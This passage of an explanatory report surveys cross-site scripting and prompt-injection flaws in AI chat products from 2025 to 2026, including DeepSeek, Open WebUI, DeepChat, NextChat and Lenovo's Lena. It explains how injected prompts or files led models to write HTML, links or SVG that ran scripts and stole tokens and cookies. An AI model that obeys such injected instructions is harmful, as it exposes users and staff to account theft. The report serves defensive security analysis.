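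In 2026, prompt injection still had no general solution. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a June talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and OWASP contributor. Fogel gave the familiar reason that nothing reliably separates the operator's instructions from the user's question or from retrieved text. He thinks the consequences are more serious now because many systems can act for their users. He wants developers to put more effort into limiting what a model can do after an injection succeeds.

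McHugh and colleagues recommend CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the model reads any untrusted text, so that the text can't change the plan. They report that it completed, with security guarantees, 77% of the tasks in a standard test, while a system without the defence completed 84%.

Fogel also discussed Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an AI agent becomes critically exploitable when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. DeepSeek's model read the untrusted file, but it had no access to the login token and needed no tool to send data. The script in the page supplied both abilities, so a developer who checked only what the model could do would have missed the danger.

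## Similar flaws in DeepSeek and other chat products, 2025 and 2026

Less than six months after DeepSeek fixed the flaw Rehberger had reported, its chat page again ran JavaScript from one of the model's answers. *Hacking AI with Markdown* (2025), by the Indonesian security group N45HT, describes the new flaw. The researchers asked the model to display a Markdown link with an address beginning "javascript:". The page turned it into a working link, and clicking it opened a dialog box showing the page's domain. According to N45HT, a user generally had to hold down Ctrl while clicking, because the page had marked the link to open in a new tab.

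The group published its post on 9 May 2025, with screenshots dated that day and the day before, and last edited it on 4 September. The group wrote that DeepSeek fixed the flaw by sanitising Markdown properly, but didn't give a date. DeepSeek must have fixed it by 4 September, and perhaps within a day or two of the discovery if the first version of the post mentioned the fix.

The researchers typed the link into the chat themselves, so they demonstrated only self-XSS. An uploaded file might have made the model write the same link, but they don't report trying this or reading the login token. In a comment below the post, the site's administrator rated the severity low.

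The report also contains a clue about the 2024 fix, which DeepSeek never explained. Both likely repairs, removing iframe tags or showing raw HTML as text, would have left Markdown links untouched, although DeepSeek may also have changed the page in the meantime.

### A disputed flaw on a separate domain

On 3 September 2025, MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, published CVE-2025-26210. The entry first described XSS in DeepSeek R1 through V3.1 that let a remote attacker run code through "unspecified input fields". Two days later, MITRE narrowed the description to JavaScript running on the domain run-html-chat.deepseeksvc.com. It added that some third parties consider this intended behaviour, and the entry now has the tag "disputed".

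CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, first scored the flaw 9.8 on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. It lowered the score to 8.8 on 8 September, when it changed its assessment to say that an attack requires the victim to do something. For both scores, CISA assumed that an attacker could seriously damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system.

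The domain's name suggests that DeepSeek uses it to preview web pages the model has written. ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* (2025) covers an address there with "usercontent" in its path, a common label for material that a site's own programmers didn't write. The scan reached only an error page, so the evidence is little more than the domain's name and that label. If both are accurate, the domain is meant to run scripts.

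A script on the preview domain could not have read Anna's token the way Rehberger's did, because her token was in the localStorage of chat.deepseek.com, which has a different host and therefore a different origin. Cookies don't help the attacker either, because browsers can share them among subdomains of one domain, but deepseeksvc.com is not a subdomain of deepseek.com.

The separation could still fail if the chat page passed the token to the preview or rendered messages from the preview as HTML. If all previews share one origin, a script in one might also read data saved by another. MITRE mentions none of these possibilities, and without one of them a score of 8.8 is hard to justify.

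MITRE also leaves out what the victim has to do, whether the preview runs in a sandboxed frame, and who the third parties are. It lists no fix and no statement from DeepSeek, which could be because the company regarded the behaviour as a feature or because nobody there replied.

### Scripts in images

MITRE published the other DeepSeek entry, CVE-2025-63872, on 2 December 2025. According to its one-sentence description, V3.2 allows JavaScript to run through SVG content written by the model. SVG is an image format that describes shapes with text tags and can also contain scripts. A browser ignores these scripts when a page loads the SVG through an ordinary image tag, but may run them when the page inserts the SVG among its own tags or opens it as a separate document.

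CISA gave this flaw a severity score of 6.1, assuming that an attacker could read or change only a limited amount of data. CISA recorded no exploitation, and MITRE lists no fix or workaround. The most important missing fact is which domain the script ran on. If it ran on chat.deepseek.com, it could probably have read the login token, and 6.1 would be too low. If it ran on the preview domain, the case would raise the same dispute as CVE-2025-26210.

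### Previews in other products

NextChat, an open-source chat program, also previews web pages written by a model. MITRE's *CVE-2025-50733* (2025), published on 22 August, describes an attack in which a crafted prompt makes the model write a malicious page and the user views the preview. The preview frame's sandbox permits scripts, and according to MITRE, a script in the page could steal API keys (secret strings that let a program use a paid service) from localStorage. CISA scored the flaw 6.1. MITRE gives no affected version or fix.

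The theft may not have been possible, judging by a copy of NextChat's preview code on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. That copy's sandbox permits scripts, forms and dialog boxes but doesn't restore the page's own origin, so a script in the frame could open a dialog box but not read NextChat's localStorage. The discoverer may have tested a different version.

In this copy, the surrounding page accepts messages from the frame without checking them enough, but it uses them only for the frame's height and the name of a downloaded file. A dialog box from a preview is therefore weak evidence of harm. Rehberger's dialog box was much stronger evidence because it displayed the token.

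Hugging Face deliberately made a similar choice in its chat interface. In a note on a code change, available through SemanticDiff, its developers explain that generated pages may run scripts but cannot access the application's cookies, storage or page content. The developers also block downloads and access to the camera and microphone. Previews open automatically, even in a shared conversation, so the user cannot first decide whether to trust the code. The developers removed permission for dialog boxes because a dialog box could block the surrounding page.

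### Checks in the wrong place

Open WebUI is a free chat interface that organisations can run on their own servers. Users with permission can set up a model for their colleagues and write a description of it. OSV's *GHSA-gf5m-wcrh-7928* (2026), an advisory in a database of flaws in open-source software, explains how a description could run a script. The flaw, CVE-2026-44721, has a severity score of 7.3.

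The page encoded the angle brackets in the description before converting the Markdown to HTML, so a Markdown link with a "javascript:" address was not blocked. The script ran when a colleague selected the model and clicked the link. The advisory demonstrates the step Rehberger left out, sending the token from localStorage to another server. If the token belonged to an administrator, the attacker could then run programs on the organisation's server.

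In this case a person wrote the dangerous text, so no prompt injection was necessary. The same field had an earlier XSS flaw, caused by an exception for video tags. The developers removed the exception in version 0.4.0, but this did not fix the second flaw, which involved links and remained until version 0.9.0. That version runs the sanitiser DOMPurify after the conversion, as other parts of the program already did. WeiChi Lin of the insurance group Sompo Holdings is credited with the discovery. According to the advisory, Claude helped search the code for places that insert unsanitised HTML.

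In 2026, Escape, a company that sells automated security tests, reported a different flaw, which its testing agent had found in customer chat widgets at two unrelated companies, weeks apart. Both widgets used react-markdown, a converter that normally shows raw HTML as text. The developers had added a plug-in that turns the text back into working tags, but they had not put a sanitiser after it.

The converter still checked web addresses, but only in a fixed list of attributes. The list didn't include srcdoc, an iframe attribute that holds an HTML document instead of an address. A script in that document runs with the chat page's origin unless the iframe has a sandbox.

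Escape recommends either removing the plug-in, which tables, links and code blocks don't need, or sanitising after it runs. According to Escape, even a team that knows this rule can get the order wrong, because a sanitiser at the end may delete the output of other plug-ins, such as those for formulas and diagrams. Developers then move the sanitiser earlier until those features work again, and it ends up before the step that creates the dangerous tags.

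The post advertises Escape's product and doesn't name either customer, so outsiders can't check the two findings. It includes no severity score and no information on whether the companies fixed the flaw. Its description of the converter is detailed enough for developers to check their own code for the same flaw.

DeepChat, another open-source chat program, twice failed to sanitise content properly. *CVE-2025-66481* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in how the program draws diagrams from text. DeepChat had recently patched this feature, but the filter missed dangerous attributes written in an unusual way. The flaw received a severity score of 9.6 because a script in the chat could run programs on the victim's computer. No fix existed when the entry appeared on 9 December.

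The following May, OSV's *CVE-2026-43900* (2026) described a way around DeepChat's sanitiser for SVG images. An attacker could write parts of the image as HTML character codes, which the sanitiser didn't recognise as dangerous. The flaw scored 9.3, and version 1.0.4-beta.1 fixed it.

The closest parallel to Rehberger's attack is a flaw in NoteGen, a note-taking program. Escape cites the flaw, CVE-2026-17496, in which a malicious reference file contained instructions for the model to write HTML. The model's answer included an image tag with a script attached, and the script ran in a window with special privileges on the user's computer.

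### When other people open the chat

Testers at Quarkslab, a security company, found a self-XSS flaw in a chat for medical patients. They made the model write an iframe much like Rehberger's, but noted that the flaw mattered only if they could pass the script on to other users. Many chat products make that possible by letting people share conversations.

OSV's *GHSA-9f4f-jv96-8766* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Open WebUI. The program allowed certain iframe tags in order to display uploaded files. It checked that a tag contained the start of a permitted address, then inserted the entire tag without checking the rest. An attacker could add an attribute that ran a script when the frame loaded, send the tag as a message in their own chat, and share the chat. The script ran every time someone opened the chat and could steal that person's login token.

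On Open WebUI's public community site, the script could also have posted an infected chat to each visitor's profile, spreading from user to user. The flaw had a severity score of 7.4 and was fixed in version 0.6.6. The attacker's own message was enough to carry out the attack, without hidden instructions or any particular response from the model.

Escape points out that a similar attack on a customer-service chat can reach the company's staff. When a customer asks for a human, an employee, who often has more access than the customer, opens the transcript. Researchers at the news site Cybernews demonstrated this on Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot. They needed only one 400-character prompt, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025).

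The prompt instructed Lena, Lenovo's chatbot, to end its answer with an image, and the resulting HTML sent the attacker the session cookies of anyone who opened the conversation. After a transfer to a human agent, the attacker got the agent's cookies too, according to the Cybernews report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Lenovo has since taken steps to protect its systems.

### What the reports have in common

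The table lists the main cases. The 7.4 score uses a newer version of CVSS, so small differences from the other scores mean little.

| Product and year of disclosure | Where the script got in | What the victim did | Score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Markdown link | Clicked the link | None | Reported, by September 2025 |
| DeepSeek, CVE-2025-26210 | Apparently a preview on a separate domain | Not specified | 8.8, disputed | None listed |
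| DeepSeek, CVE-2025-63872 | SVG image | Not specified | 6.1 | None listed |
| Open WebUI, 2025 | Iframe in a message | Opened a shared chat | 7.4 | Version 0.6.6 |
| Lenovo's Lena, 2025 | HTML for an image | Opened the conversation | None | Lenovo took protective steps |
| NextChat, CVE-2025-50733 | Preview frame | Viewed the preview | 6.1 | None listed |
| DeepChat, CVE-2025-66481 | Diagram | Not specified | 9.6 | None at publication |
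| Open WebUI, CVE-2026-44721 | Link in a model's description | Selected the model and clicked | 7.3 | Version 0.9.0 |
| DeepChat, CVE-2026-43900 | SVG image | Not specified | 9.3 | Version 1.0.4-beta.1 |
| Two widgets tested by Escape, 2026 | Document inside an iframe | Opened the transcript | None | Not stated |

Developers seem to have learned that chat text needs checking, but the checks in Open WebUI, DeepChat and the two widgets ran too early or covered too little. DeepSeek, Open WebUI and DeepChat each fixed one way to inject a script, and another was reported later. Chat pages have also gained features that turn text into active content, such as diagrams and previews, and each feature needs its own protection. Keeping previews on a separate origin is the clearest improvement, because it limits the damage even when a malicious script runs.

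These reports can't show how common such flaws are or whether they are becoming more common, because nobody knows how many chat products researchers tested without finding any, or how many flaws companies fixed without disclosing them. Open-source programs are probably overrepresented, since anyone can read their code and their users need to know when to update. Tools like Claude and Escape's agent also make flaws easier to find, so reports could increase even if flaws become less common.

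Database dates can also mislead. The Open WebUI flaw in shared chats entered the US government's vulnerability database in May 2025, but the advisory in OSV dates from July 2026. Counting DeepSeek's two CVE entries would miss Rehberger's finding and the Markdown link, the two flaws that DeepSeek reportedly fixed, and would include one entry that may not describe a flaw.
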